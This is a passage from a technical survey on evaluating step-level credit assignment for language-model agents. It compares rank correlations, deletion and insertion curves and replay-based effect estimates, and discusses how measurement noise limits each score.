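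The credits for one run sum to its return minus the expected return with every action replaced. If the purchase succeeded and the baseline succeeds 10% of the time, the total is 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the Shapley values in the table. The extra 0.1 comes from luck in the recorded run.

This reference suits credit meant to explain one particular outcome, but it requires a choice of baseline policy. Li and colleagues list uniformly random actions, a fixed earlier policy and the agent's own policy, which they use for training. In the purchase run, suppose the baseline policy always logs in but never finds the product code. Replacing A then changes nothing. The Shapley values, computed from success probabilities, become 0 for A and D and 0.4 for B and C. Against this reference, rho is −0.894 for P, the lowest value possible for a ranking without ties, and 0.447 for Q. The login is still indispensable,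 but the Shapley values don't show this because the baseline policy always logs in.

The method is also harder to apply to language-model agents than to the three small tabular environments in which Li and colleagues tested it. In those environments, a simulated run can return to a recorded state by chance and continue with the recorded actions. A language-model agent's state usually includes the whole transcript, so one different action prevents any later match. The agent then chooses all the later "kept" actions afresh. If its own policy is also the baseline, the expected outcome depends only on the first step at which the new action differs from the recorded one.

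### Uniform credit and runs without differences

Under GRPO's uniform credit all the ranks are equal, so the numerator and the denominator of rho are both zero and the correlation is undefined. Reporting it as zero would wrongly suggest that the credit ranks the steps in an order unrelated to their effects.

Averaging the correlation over random orders of the tied steps, as for deletion curves, gives uniform credit a score of zero. That is reasonable for comparing it with other methods, as long as the same rule covers ties in every method. Dropping runs where the correlation is undefined is riskier, because a method that gives every step equal credit whenever a run is difficult would then be scored only on the easy runs.

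The same problem arises when the measured effects are all equal. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) compared the credits of learned critics with credits from replay, using four random seeds and 64 cases per seed. All twenty possible actions had the same replay credit in 31, 19, 47 and 29 of those cases, so Spearman's rho was undefined in 126 of 256 cases, or nearly half. The average over the remaining cases describes only situations in which the choice of action made a measurable difference.

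### Correlation within runs and across runs

An evaluator with many runs can compute rho for each run and average the results, or pool all steps and compute rho once. The average measures how well the credit orders steps within a run. The pooled value also depends on differences between runs, so it can have the opposite sign from the average.

In both cases below, one run has two steps, the other has four, and each run's credits sum to 1.

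| Case | Run | Step effects | Credits | Rho within the run | Pooled rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | 0.8, 0.7 | 0.45, 0.55 | −1 | 0.371 |
| 1 | Long | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | −1 | 0.371 |
| 2 | Short | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.60, 0.40 | 1 | −0.371 |
| 2 | Long | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.34, 0.28, 0.22, 0.16 | 1 | −0.371 |

In case 1, the credit ranks the steps within each run in the reverse order of their measured effects, yet the pooled correlation is positive. Steps in the short run have larger credits because fewer steps share the reward, and they also happen to have larger effects. In case 2, the credit ranks the steps within each run correctly, but the short run's steps have large credits and small effects, so pooling hides the agreement within runs.

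Pooling steps from different runs can give even GRPO a positive score, although it assigns the same credit to every step in a run. That credit is positive in successful runs and negative in failed ones. Removing a step often harms a successful run but can't harm a run with no chance of success, so the pooled correlation tends to be positive.

Correlation within runs is therefore the better test of step credit. But it is coarse for short runs, since a two-step run without ties can only score 1 or −1. An evaluator can require a minimum number of steps or give longer runs more weight. In either case, confidence intervals should come from resampling whole runs, because steps from one run share a task and history and so are not independent.

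### Testing credit sizes on sets of steps

Faithfulness correlation and infidelity, two more scores from research on explaining classifiers, test whether the credits of several steps add up to the effect of removing them together. If $c_i$ is the credit of step $i$, faithfulness correlation is the Pearson correlation

$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}c_i,\;v(N)-v(N\setminus S)\Bigr)$$

over random sets $S$ of one chosen size. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the same two quantities, so lower is better:

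$$\mathrm{INFD}=\mathbb E_S\Bigl[\Bigl(\sum_{i\in S}c_i-\bigl(v(N)-v(N\setminus S)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

The purchase run is small enough to use every set of each size.

| Steps removed together | Correlation, P | Correlation, Q | Infidelity, P | Infidelity, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.422 | 0.011 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 3 | undefined | undefined | 0.071 | 0.021 |

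For single steps, the correlation is the Pearson correlation with removal effects, and P does far better than Q. For pairs, Q has a slightly higher correlation, and the two have equal infidelity. For sets of three, the correlation is undefined because removing any three steps lowers success by the same amount, 0.8, and Q has much lower infidelity.

The verdict changes because larger sets can contain both sources of the product code. Removing B and C together lowers success by 0.8. P gives the pair a total credit of only 0.15, while Q gives it 0.60. But Q also gives a total of 0.45 to the search and the help page, and removing those two together has no effect.

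No credit can match all of these effects. If no credit is negative, the zero effects of the pairs {B, D} and {C, D} force all three credits to be zero, but the credits of B and C would have to sum to 0.8. Even the exact Shapley values reach a correlation of only 0.816 on pairs. A correlation below 1 can therefore come from redundancy in the run as well as from bad credit, so reporting the score of the exact or estimated Shapley values gives a useful comparison.

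Infidelity also depends on the scale of the credits. Multiplying them all by 10 leaves every correlation unchanged but makes infidelity much worse. This matters for credits taken from training, which developers often centre on zero or divide by a standard deviation. Such credits no longer measure changes in success probability, so the evaluator needs to rescale them before computing infidelity, or use correlation instead.

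### Ranking alternative messages at one point

Rank correlation can also compare several possible actions at a single point in a run. *Contextual Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way to test C3, a method for training teams of language-model agents. In the main setup, a Reasoner agent plans the solution to a mathematics problem, and an Actor agent reads the plan and writes the answer.

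C3 restores the run to the point before a message, samples several alternative messages, and lets the team continue from each one to a final answer. The credit of message $j$ is its average reward minus the average reward of the others:

$$\hat A_j=\bar R_j-\bar R_{-j}$$

To test this credit, Chen and colleagues took 100 points not used to train the comparison method, with four alternative messages at each. C3 estimated the credits from four continuations per message. The reference was the average reward over 16 fresh continuations per message. At each point they computed Spearman's rho between the messages' order by estimated credit and their order by reference reward. They excluded the 21 points where the reference or either method gave all four messages the same value, and averaged rho over the other 79.

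C3 reached a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.29 for a critic, a model trained to predict the reward from the text of the context and the message. A second set of 16 continuations agreed with the first at 0.73, measured on 88 points, so C3 came close to the limit set by noise in the reference. Even when the critic was trained on up to four times as many runs, the top of its 95% interval never rose above 0.45, while C3's interval started at 0.59.

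C3's high score is unsurprising because its credit estimates the same quantity as the reference, using a quarter as many continuations. The experiment shows that four continuations were enough to recover most of the order at these points, and that a critic trained on the same kind of data could not replace them.

The correlation compares alternative messages at the same point in a run, so it does not test whether C3 ranks the steps of the run correctly. A method could order four possible plans correctly without showing whether the plan or the final calculation mattered more. A single point is also a coarse test because, with only four messages and no ties, rho can change only in steps of 0.2.

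The March 2026 version of the paper reported a much lower "credit fidelity" for C3, a Spearman correlation of 0.270 with the target credit. That figure comes from a different setup, so the difference isn't evidence that C3 improved. That version also reported a drop from 0.273 to 0.262 when the average subtracted from a message's reward included the message itself. With equal numbers of continuations, including it only multiplies every credit at that point by the same positive factor, which can't change their ranking. The drop must have another cause, such as differences between the trained models or chance.

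### Finding the few steps that matter

When only a few steps in a long run have any effect, rank correlation mostly reflects how a method orders the unimportant steps. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) therefore use scores that measure how well rare items are found. They ask whether a language model can tell from written reasoning which steps mattered to the model that wrote it.

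They measured a step's effect by stopping the reasoning before and after it and sampling 50 completions from each point. The effect is the change in the probability of reaching the model's original answer, correct or not. He and colleagues define a step's contribution by the same subtraction, $v_t-v_{t-1}$. In one geometry solution, two sentences begin by suggesting that there may be an error. The first had no effect, while the second, which led the model to find a wrong sign, raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

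Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that its effect was larger than 0.1 in either direction. For Qwen3-1.7B with its extended thinking mode off, only 1.8% of the steps in the main test set qualified. They then asked other models to rate each step and scored the ratings by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of selected steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that are selected. Random ratings score about 0.018. Because the labels are noisy, the researchers also estimated a ceiling on the score by using half of the completions to predict labels computed from the other half.

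Untrained judges did better than chance as they got larger, but the best one scored only a ninth of the ceiling. Critics trained on measured effects from other problems did better, with a large difference between correct and incorrect solutions:

| Solutions | Trained critics | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Ending in a wrong answer | 0.28–0.30 | 0.6 |
| Ending in a correct answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

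Even the figures for wrong answers may overstate the critics' understanding, because the consequential step in those solutions is often the one that states the final answer, and a critic can learn to pick that step without following the reasoning. The weak result for correct solutions is harder to attribute to noisy labels, since the ceiling accounts for that noise. It is evidence against substituting a model's reading of the text for measured effects, at least for reasoning by small models on mathematics problems.

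These labels also miss some steps that the answer needs. Du and colleagues give the example of evaluating a logical expression. A capable model may reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning, so a step that computes part of the expression has no effect on the probability of a right answer, although changing the step's result could make the answer wrong. The login that an agent performs in every run is a similar case.

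*My FAULT* also tests against a single decisive step in each failed run, chosen by a language model. In its method, FAULT, the agent diagnoses its own finished run and supports each error it reports with a quotation from the step. FAULT then spreads a penalty over the steps with confirmed quotations. The judge, Qwen3.8-Max, chose the decisive step without seeing the penalties.

The study ranks the steps by penalty and computes mean reciprocal rank (MRR), using the best-ranked step within one step of the judge's choice. FAULT scored 0.494, compared with 0.266 for random ranking and 0.303 for GiGPO, which gives each step separate credit. The one-step tolerance makes the test considerably easier. Without it, a random ranking of a 30-step run would score only about 0.13. FAULT's most penalized step exactly matched the judge's choice in 82 of 300 runs, while picking a step at random would match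 in about 10.

GRPO scored 0.306 on a smaller sample of 48 runs, slightly above GiGPO. GRPO's credit varied slightly between steps because training also penalized invalid actions, and the judge sometimes chose one of those steps. A simple penalty for invalid actions did about as well on this test as GiGPO's comparison of states. But each method was scored on its own failed runs, so differences between the runs may have affected all of these comparisons.

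FAULT clearly agrees with the judge more often than the other methods do, but the judge's choices are untested and not very stable. When the judge labelled 48 runs a second time, its second choice was within one step of its first in only 75% of them. FAULT's credit also comes from a language model reading the transcript, so it could share the judge's mistakes about which steps look decisive. Replacing the chosen step in each run and counting successes would test both the penalties and the judge.

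### Training does not need the right order

Haiyue Zhang's objection in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, that training can succeed with the steps in the wrong order, rests on a short calculation. In a policy-gradient update, the credit of an action $a$ multiplies the direction that would make the action more likely. The average contribution of a baseline $b(h)$, which depends only on the history $h$ before the action, is therefore

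$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[b(h)\nabla\log\pi(a\mid h)\bigr]=b(h)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)=b(h)\,\nabla 1=0$$

Adding the same amount to every action's credit doesn't change the average update, because the action probabilities always sum to 1. Developers deliberately subtract such an amount, called a baseline, because a good one makes the updates less noisy.

Each step has a different history, so the baseline can differ from step to step. Suppose the first step of the purchase task receives an average credit of 0.63 over many runs, and the developer subtracts this from A's credit under P. A's credit falls from 0.70 to 0.07, and the order changes from A, D, B, C to D, B, A, C. Rho drops from 0.775 to −0.258 against removal effects and from 0.316 to −0.632 against the Shapley values. Subtracting the baseline does not change the expected update.

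The result is exact only for the basic form of the update, at the policy that generated the runs. Common training algorithms such as PPO limit how far an update can go, and the limit depends on whether the credit is positive or negative, so a large baseline can change what the agent learns. Still, the objection is sound within these limits. A rank correlation, whether high or low, doesn't show how well the credit will train an agent.

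That restricts what an evaluator can infer about training, but it doesn't apply to claims about which step mattered. A developer who reads the shifted credits to find out why the purchase succeeded would start with the help page, even though the same numbers would be harmless in a training update. If someone presents credit as an explanation of a run, the ranking of steps is part of the claim, and interventions can show it to be wrong.

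Chen and colleagues' comparison is more appropriate for credit used only in training. All four messages share one history, so any baseline shifts their credits equally and leaves their order unchanged. A critic that predicts one value for each history therefore can't help order the messages, however accurate it is.

Comparing different steps requires a fixed baseline, and the natural choices give different values. Chen and colleagues compared two of them, the average reward of the sampled messages and the reward after deleting the message, at 150 points in runs by a team of three agents. At the 52 points where the message strongly influenced the later answer and the alternatives differed in value, the middle half of the gaps between the two baselines ranged from −0.08 to 0.19. Some of this spread is sampling noise, but gaps of that size would be enough to reorder B, C and D, whose credits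 under P differ by only 0.05 from one to the next.

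## How far replayed effects can be trusted as a ranking

A step's measured effect is an estimate from a limited number of continuations, and a second set can rank the steps differently. When this happens often, even perfect credit has a low rank correlation with the measured effects. An evaluator has to know how well the measured effects agree with a repeat measurement of the same steps before attributing a low score to the credit.

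### The error with 16 continuations

Suppose an evaluator restores a run to one step, executes the recorded action and lets the agent continue to the end. They do this $n$ times, and then $n$ times for each of four alternative actions. An arm is one of these actions together with its continuations. The step effect here is the success rate of the recorded action minus the mean success rate of the four alternatives. If every arm has a true success probability of $p$, the standard error of the effect is

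$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(1+\frac14\right)}$$

With 16 continuations per arm and $p=0.5$, this is 0.14. If the true effects of two steps differ by 0.1, the measurement will put them in the wrong order about 31% of the time.

With 500 continuations per arm, the standard error falls to 0.025, and the same two steps come out in the wrong order about 0.2% of the time. But with five arms, that requires 2,500 continuations per step, or 75,000 for a 30-step run.

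The error is smaller when success is very rare or very common, but tied effects then become a problem. If every arm succeeds 1% of the time, all 80 continuations fail in 45% of measurements, and those measured effects are exactly zero.

### How noise limits the correlation

Noise in the measured effects pulls their correlation with credit towards zero, which statisticians call attenuation. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, met the problem when testing predictions of how a model changes if developers leave out some of its training data. Each test means retraining the model, and retraining gives a slightly different result every time. For step effects measured with $K$ continuations per arm, their formula becomes

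$$r_{\text{observed}}=\frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/K}}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the Pearson correlation between the credit and the true effects. The ratio $\lambda$ is the noise variance of an effect measured with one continuation per arm, divided by the variance of the true effects across steps.

Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the success rate is near 0.5, so $\lambda$ is about 31. Perfect credit would then have a correlation of only 0.58 with the replayed effects at 16 continuations per arm, and 0.97 at 500. Credit that has a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects would have a correlation of 0.29 with the replayed effects at 16 continuations per arm.

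An evaluator who doesn't know the true effects can still estimate this ceiling by measuring every step twice. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences. Here it is $1/(1+\lambda/K)$, so the ceiling is the square root of the reliability. As *Post-transcriptional regulation across human tissues* (2015) explains for measurements in biology, the correlation between two independent, equally reliable measurements estimates their reliability. If two sets of continuations correlate at 0.64, perfect credit scores could reach a correlation of about 0.8 with either set.

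The ceiling is therefore higher than the agreement between the two sets. Chen and colleagues' two sets of continuations agreed at 0.73, which suggests a ceiling near 0.85, about 0.16 above C3's score of 0.69. Taking 0.73 as the ceiling would put the gap at only 0.04.

That calculation is only a rough guide, because C3's score is a rank correlation and the formula is for Pearson correlation. Vary and colleagues convert one into the other by assuming that predictions and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, which fitted their data well. Step effects are often far from normal, with most at zero and a few large. *Measurement Error and Rank Correlations* (Kitagawa, Nybom and Stuhler, 2018) gives sufficient conditions under which noise biases rank correlations towards zero, and develops a separate correction for rank correlations.

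For step credit, reporting the observed correlation next to the estimated ceiling is safer than dividing one by the other to correct for attenuation. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two scores for how hard an image is to learn, separately for each of 100 classes of images. They then applied the textbook correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. In 70 classes the corrected correlation was larger than 1 in absolute value, and the largest was about 24,000. Some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can make the result extremely large. Li and Ni's procedure therefore corrects only when both reliabilities pass a significance test.

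### Measuring the same steps twice

In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang measured replayed effects twice for a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent in the simulated household ALFWorld. Zhang took four turns spread over each of 43 recorded runs, 172 in total. Each turn had five arms, the recorded action and four alternatives, with 16 continuations per arm. The second measurement used the same turns and arms with new random seeds. Together, the two sets, called bank A and bank B, contain $43\times4\times5\times16\times2=27{,}520$ continuations.

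The banks agreed well by Pearson correlation but much less well by rank. Over all 172 turns, the Pearson correlation was 0.736 (95% interval 0.554 to 0.835), Spearman's rho was 0.330 (0.134 to 0.517), and Kendall's tau was 0.269. The gap between Pearson and Spearman was 0.406 (0.202 to 0.601), which is unlikely to be due to chance.

A few turns with large effects can produce this pattern. Their effects are large in both banks, which raises the Pearson correlation, while the many turns with effects near zero change rank between banks. The data fit this explanation. An older measurement of the same 172 turns, with three continuations per arm, gave an effect of exactly zero for 105 of them. Even with 16 continuations, the confidence interval excluded zero for only three turns in bank B and one in bank A. The median interval width in bank B was 0.589.

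Zhang also compared smaller parts of bank A with the whole of bank B. The "expected" columns in this table show what the attenuation formula predicts if we take the last row as given.

| Continuations per arm in A | Pearson | Expected | Spearman | Expected | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.33 | 0.236 | 0.10 | 0.136 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.50 | 0.283 | 0.17 | 0.092 |
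| 8 | 0.620 | 0.65 | 0.300 | 0.26 | 0.071 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.74 | 0.330 | 0.33 | 0.056 |

Pearson correlation grows roughly as the formula predicts. Spearman's rho starts higher than predicted and then grows more slowly, so the formula is a poor way to calculate how many continuations would make the order stable. The four rows share continuations, so they are not separate experiments.

The banks agreed better on the order within runs, which is the order that credit has to match. The median rho within a run was 0.600, with an interval from 0.316 to 0.800.

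This median covers only 29 of the 43 runs. In the other 14, at least one bank measured the same effect for all four turns, which leaves rho undefined. Each run has six pairs of turns, 258 in total, and 108 of them tied in at least one bank. The banks agreed on the order of 103 of the remaining 150 pairs, or 69%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Replay therefore gives some information about the order of steps, but with 16 continuations per arm it orders a large minority of the untied pairs inconsistently and leaves many other pairs tied.

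### Two credit scores against the replayed effects

Zhang compared two kinds of credit with the older measurement, which covered more turns but had only about three continuations per arm. For the first kind, a larger language model read the run and scored each step −1, 0 or 1. The second is hindsight credit, adapted from a training method called HCAPO. The agent's own model reads a prompt that includes the run's outcome, and a step gets more credit if the model then assigns a higher probability to that step's action.

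The judge's scores had a median within-run rho of 0.114 (interval 0.027 to 0.168) on the 32 runs where rho was defined. This association is weak but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0024). It may arise simply because the judge gives higher scores to certain types of action or to a certain stage of the run. The hindsight credit had a median rho of 0.019 (interval −0.109 to 0.081) on 37 runs, so it is unclear whether it is associated with the effects at all.

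Neither number is a good measure of the credit's quality, because the reference was so noisy. On the 172 turns that Zhang measured again, the older effects had a pooled rho of only 0.063 with bank B, so even perfect credit might have scored low against them.

With bank B as the reference, the judge's median rises to 0.775 (interval 0 to 0.775), but on only 13 of the 43 runs. The older measurement also gives 0.775 on those 13 runs, so the increase comes from the selection of runs, not from the extra continuations. The hindsight credit has a median of 0.200 on 23 runs (interval −0.316 to 0.600).

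### Does credit find the right place to intervene?

Credit could be useful without ordering every step correctly, for example by pointing to a good place to restart a failed run. Zhang tested this on the 30 failed runs, using each score to choose one of the four turns, usually the one with the least credit. For a third score, confidence, the chosen turn was the one where the agent's model had given its own action the lowest probability. At the chosen turn, the evaluator picked the alternative action with the most successes in bank A and measured its success rate in bank B.

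| Turn chosen by | Success with the alternative | Success repeating the recorded action | Gain over repeating, in points | Gain over the random turn, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight credit | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.54 (0.6 to 20.6) | 3.33 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Confidence | 10.2% | 1.7% | 8.54 (0.6 to 20.6) | 3.33 (−2.1 to 13.3) |
| Judge | 10.4% | 5.4% | 5.00 (−0.2 to 13.5) | 3.54 (0.0 to 9.0) |
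| Random choice | 6.9% | 3.8% | 3.13 (−1.7 to 11.7) | – |

The alternative action gained 8.54 points over executing the recorded action again at the same turn. This comparison tests whether the alternative action helps. It doesn't show that the credit chose a good turn, because the search for an alternative might have worked as well at other turns. Testing the choice of turn requires a comparison with randomly chosen turns, searched in the same way. The advantage over those turns was 3.33 points, and its interval includes zero.

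The first comparison is so flattering because its 8.54 points combine three effects. Averaged over all four turns, without using the score to choose one, the alternatives beat the recorded action by 3.75 points. Another 2.45 points come from repeats of the recorded action succeeding less often at the chosen turns than at an average turn. This could mean that the score picked out bad actions, or only that it picked out moments when the run was nearly lost. The remaining 2.34 points are the extra success from acting at the chosen turn instead of an average one, and the interval for this part also includes zero.

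Thirty failures are too few to rule out that the hindsight credit helps in choosing a turn. In a simulation based on the observed spread of results, a true 5-point advantage for the credit would be detected 45% of the time with 30 failures and over 90% of the time with 80. Hindsight credit and confidence gave matching results, but they chose the same turn in 23 of the 30 runs, so these results should not be counted as two separate confirmations.

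In the original banks, choosing the alternative action by success counts gave 7.5 points more than taking the first alternative on the list. Zhang later ran two new banks on the same failures and used the score to choose from all 1,324 eligible turns. The advantage fell to 0.8 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 3.8. Both the turns and the continuations had changed, so the cause of the drop is unclear. In the new banks, removing the outcome from the hindsight prompt made no detectable difference.

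These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model in one simulated household. The model rarely recovered from these failures whatever it did, so there were many ties. A stronger agent, or tasks where one action often decides the outcome, could give a much more stable ranking with the same number of continuations.

### Good predictions of return, bad credit

Replay that is too noisy to rank actions may still be precise enough to show that credit has the wrong size. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* shows this clearly. Its author, Moghaddasi, built a simulator called FLARE in which a team of eight hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft fights a spreading fire. At each step, every member chooses one of 20 actions. A critic credits an action with the team's predicted return minus the average predicted return over all 20 actions, weighted by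 how likely the member is to choose each one.

Four such critics predicted the return well, with an $R^2$ between 0.91 and 0.95, where 1 means perfect prediction. Moghaddasi then replayed each of the 20 actions to the end of the fire and computed the same difference from the measured returns. The critics' credit was 9 to 42 times larger than the credit computed from the replays. A critic that gave every action zero credit would have had a much smaller error.

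The two results are compatible because most of the variation in return comes from how the fire is already going, and a single action by one agent changes the return very little. For the critic with the highest $R^2$, the typical error in predicting the return was about 80 times the typical size of the replayed credit. The critics also trained only on the returns of actions the team took, which don't determine the values of the other 19 actions. RUDDER's credit is also a difference between predictions, so predicting the return accurately doesn't guarantee that its credit has the right size.

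More replays made the critics look worse. The ratio was between 9 and 23 with 16 replays per action, and between 20 and 42 with 64. Noise makes the replayed credit look larger than it is, and averaging over more replays removes only some of that noise, so the true ratios are probably higher still.

The critics' rankings of the actions had an average rho between −0.04 and 0.07 with the replayed rankings. A perfect critic could have scored much the same, because the replayed credits were barely reproducible. When Moghaddasi split the 16 replays into two halves, the cosine similarity between the credits from the two halves ranged from −0.45 to 0.15 across the four critics, where 1 would mean the same pattern. For one critic he raised the number of replays to 256 per action, but the measurement still missed the precision threshold he had set in advance, so he reports the order as unresolved.

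### Common random numbers

The wildfire replays were this noisy even though they used common random numbers, a standard way of making comparisons more precise. The simulator applies the same random events to every action it compares, so that the wind of chance blows equally on all of them. If $G$ and $G'$ are the returns after two actions, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(G-G')=\operatorname{Var}(G)+\operatorname{Var}(G')-2\operatorname{Cov}(G,G')$$

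Shared events usually make the two returns rise and fall together. This positive covariance makes their difference vary less without changing its average.

Sharing random events between replays can greatly reduce variance over a short horizon. FLARE also measures how much burning one agent's action prevents in a single step, by replaying that step with and without the action. In a test on 32 saved moments, the variance of this credit was 934 times larger when the two replays had separate random events than when they shared them. With separate events, 47% of the credits were negative, which would suggest that fighting the fire had spread it, compared with none when events were shared.

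Language models can also share random numbers. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) compared models on benchmark questions, using the same random numbers to pick each model's words. They reached the same conclusions as with independent random numbers, but with up to 75% fewer samples. Their theory suggests that the benefit is greatest when the two models assign similar probabilities to the next word.

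That condition is hard to meet after an intervention on an agent's step. The two branches start from different actions, so the agent reads different results and soon writes different text. The tenth random number may select a product name in one branch and a punctuation mark in the other. There is then little reason to expect shared numbers to make the branches succeed or fail together, and the covariance may fall to about zero. If it does, an evaluator would need as many continuations as with separate random numbers.

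Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee that the same branch repeats. Haiyue Zhang found that runs with identical seeds still differed because the server batched requests from different runs as they arrived. Websites and other outside services add variation that no seed controls. Evaluators can still keep some conditions the same across runs if the environment allows it, such as the stock in a simulated shop or the moment when a tool breaks down. This helps most when those conditions, rather than the agent's wording, cause most of the variation in outcomes.

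### Noise in deletion and insertion curves

Every point on a deletion or insertion curve is also an estimate. In the purchase run, a success rate of 0.9 or 0.1 measured with 16 executions has a standard error of 0.075. Comprehensiveness at $k=1$ is the difference between two such rates, so its standard error is 0.106. The area under the deletion curve has a smaller standard error, 0.035, because it averages five separately measured points. The difference between P's area of 0.20 and Q's 0.40 would be clear with 16 executions per point, but a difference of 0.05 would not.

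A more serious error arises when an evaluator uses the same executions to rank the steps and to score that ranking. This can happen with credit methods that use measured removal effects as the credit. Suppose a run has 20 steps, none of which matters, and succeeds half the time whichever step is removed. An evaluator removes each step in turn, executes the result 16 times and gives the most credit to the step whose removal produced the lowest success rate. On average, that lowest rate is 0.27. If the evaluator reuses that rate as the first point of the deletion curve, removing the top step appears to lower success by 0.23, although its true effect is zero. With new executions, the success rate would average 0.5.

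The wildfire study shows the same thing with real measurements. Moghaddasi used half of the replays to pick out pairs of actions that seemed clearly ordered. These made up at most 7% of all pairs for any critic. In the other half of the replays, the order reversed in 24% to 61% of these pairs, depending on the critic.

Independent banks prevent this. In Zhang's recovery test, bank A was used to choose the alternative actions and bank B to measure their success, so a lucky streak in bank A could not raise the score. An evaluator of curves can compute credit from one bank and measure $v(S)$ at every point with the other. The same precaution applies to choosing $k$ or the best of several credit methods. Credit that doesn't come from replays, such as a judge's scores, needs only one bank if the evaluator fixes $k$ and the credit method beforehand. Splitting the executions leaves fewer for each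 point, but the evaluator can swap the two banks and average the results, so all executions contribute to the score.

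## Why the scores disagree about the same credit

For the purchase run, P does better than Q on half of the standard scores and worse on the other half. The table shows these results, with an added column for a ranking in the order A, B, C, D.

| Score | P | Q | Better of the two | Order A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area (smaller is better) | 0.20 | 0.40 | P | 0.20 |
| Comprehensiveness at $k=1$ (higher is better) | 0.8 | 0 | P | 0.8 |
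| Spearman's rho with removal effects | 0.775 | 0.258 | P | 0.775 |
| Insertion area (larger is better) | 0.40 | 0.60 | Q | 0.60 |
| Sufficiency at $k=2$ (lower is better) | 0.8 | 0 | Q | 0 |
| Spearman's rho with Shapley values | 0.316 | 0.632 | Q | 0.949 |

No ranking without ties can beat the order A, B, C, D on any row, so an evaluator doesn't have to choose between the scores on this run. The scores disagree because the deletion area doesn't penalize P for ranking the help page too high, and the insertion area doesn't penalize Q for ranking the search above the login. Moving the help page to the end of P or swapping the first two steps of Q gives A, B, C, D.

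When two scores disagree like this, it is worth checking whether any order is best on both before concluding that the scores are at fault. Here, four of the 24 orders are best on both, those that start with the login followed by either source of the code.

### A run where no order is best on both

Sometimes no such order exists. Suppose an agent has to report the price of a flight. Steps 1 and 2 open the airline's site and read the price. Steps 3, 4 and 5 open a comparison site, filter by date and read the same price there. The run always succeeds if it keeps steps 1 and 2, or if it keeps steps 3, 4 and 5, and it always fails otherwise.

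| Order by credit | Additions until the run works | Insertion area | Removals until the run fails | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 |

If a run of $n$ steps first works at the $a$-th addition and first fails at the $b$-th removal, the areas are

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ins}}=1-\frac{a-\tfrac12}{n},\qquad \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{del}}=\frac{b-\tfrac12}{n}$$

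An order therefore maximizes the insertion area only if it minimizes $a$, which means starting with a smallest set of steps that succeeds alone. It minimizes the deletion area only if it minimizes $b$, which means starting with a smallest set of steps whose removal breaks every route.

In the flight run, {1, 2} is the only pair of steps that succeeds alone, so the best order for insertion ranks those two first. Breaking both routes takes at least one step from {1, 2} and one from {3, 4, 5}, so the best order for deletion has one of each in its top two. No order can do both, so none is best on both the insertion and deletion areas.

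The same argument applies to any run that either always succeeds or always fails, and in which extra steps never do harm. An order can be best on both areas only if a smallest working set and a smallest breaking set are nested, because both have to be at the top of the same ranking. They are nested in the purchase run, where removing {A} breaks the run and {A, B} is enough for it to work. A run with exactly two routes that share no steps always has a conflict if each route has at least two steps, because a smallest breaking set contains one step from each route and so can't contain a whole route or fit inside one.

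Insertion and deletion also disagree about exact Shapley values. These are 0.3 for steps 1 and 2 and 0.133 for each of the other three, so they rank the short route first and get the best insertion area. Their deletion area is 0.5, which is worse than the random average of 0.4. Six in ten random orders reach the best deletion area, 0.3. An evaluator who looked only at deletion would conclude that exact Shapley values are worse than guessing. Removal effects can't settle the disagreement, because removing any single step leaves one route intact and all five effects are zero.

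Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, as Møller and colleagues do for images, doesn't resolve the disagreement either. Both orders in the table score 0.2, the highest score any order gets, so the combined score doesn't show that one order is better for shortening the run and the other for breaking it.

### Five causes and a check for each

Conflicts of this kind are only one reason two scores disagree. In a real evaluation, the scores often differ in several ways at once, so the evaluator has to change one thing at a time.

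| Possible cause | Check | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeat both scores with new executions | The winner changes between repeats |
| Removal rule | Compute both scores under one rule | The disagreement disappears |
| Cut-off $k$ | Compute the score at every $k$ | The winner depends on $k$ |
| Size or sign of the credit | Replace credits with their ranks, and compare signed with absolute values | The winner changes |
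| Different claims | Hold the other four fixed | The disagreement remains |

Noise is the first explanation to consider because it can produce the same disagreements as any of the others. P and Q differ by 0.20 on each area, which is enough for their reversal to persist in a repeat with 16 executions per point.

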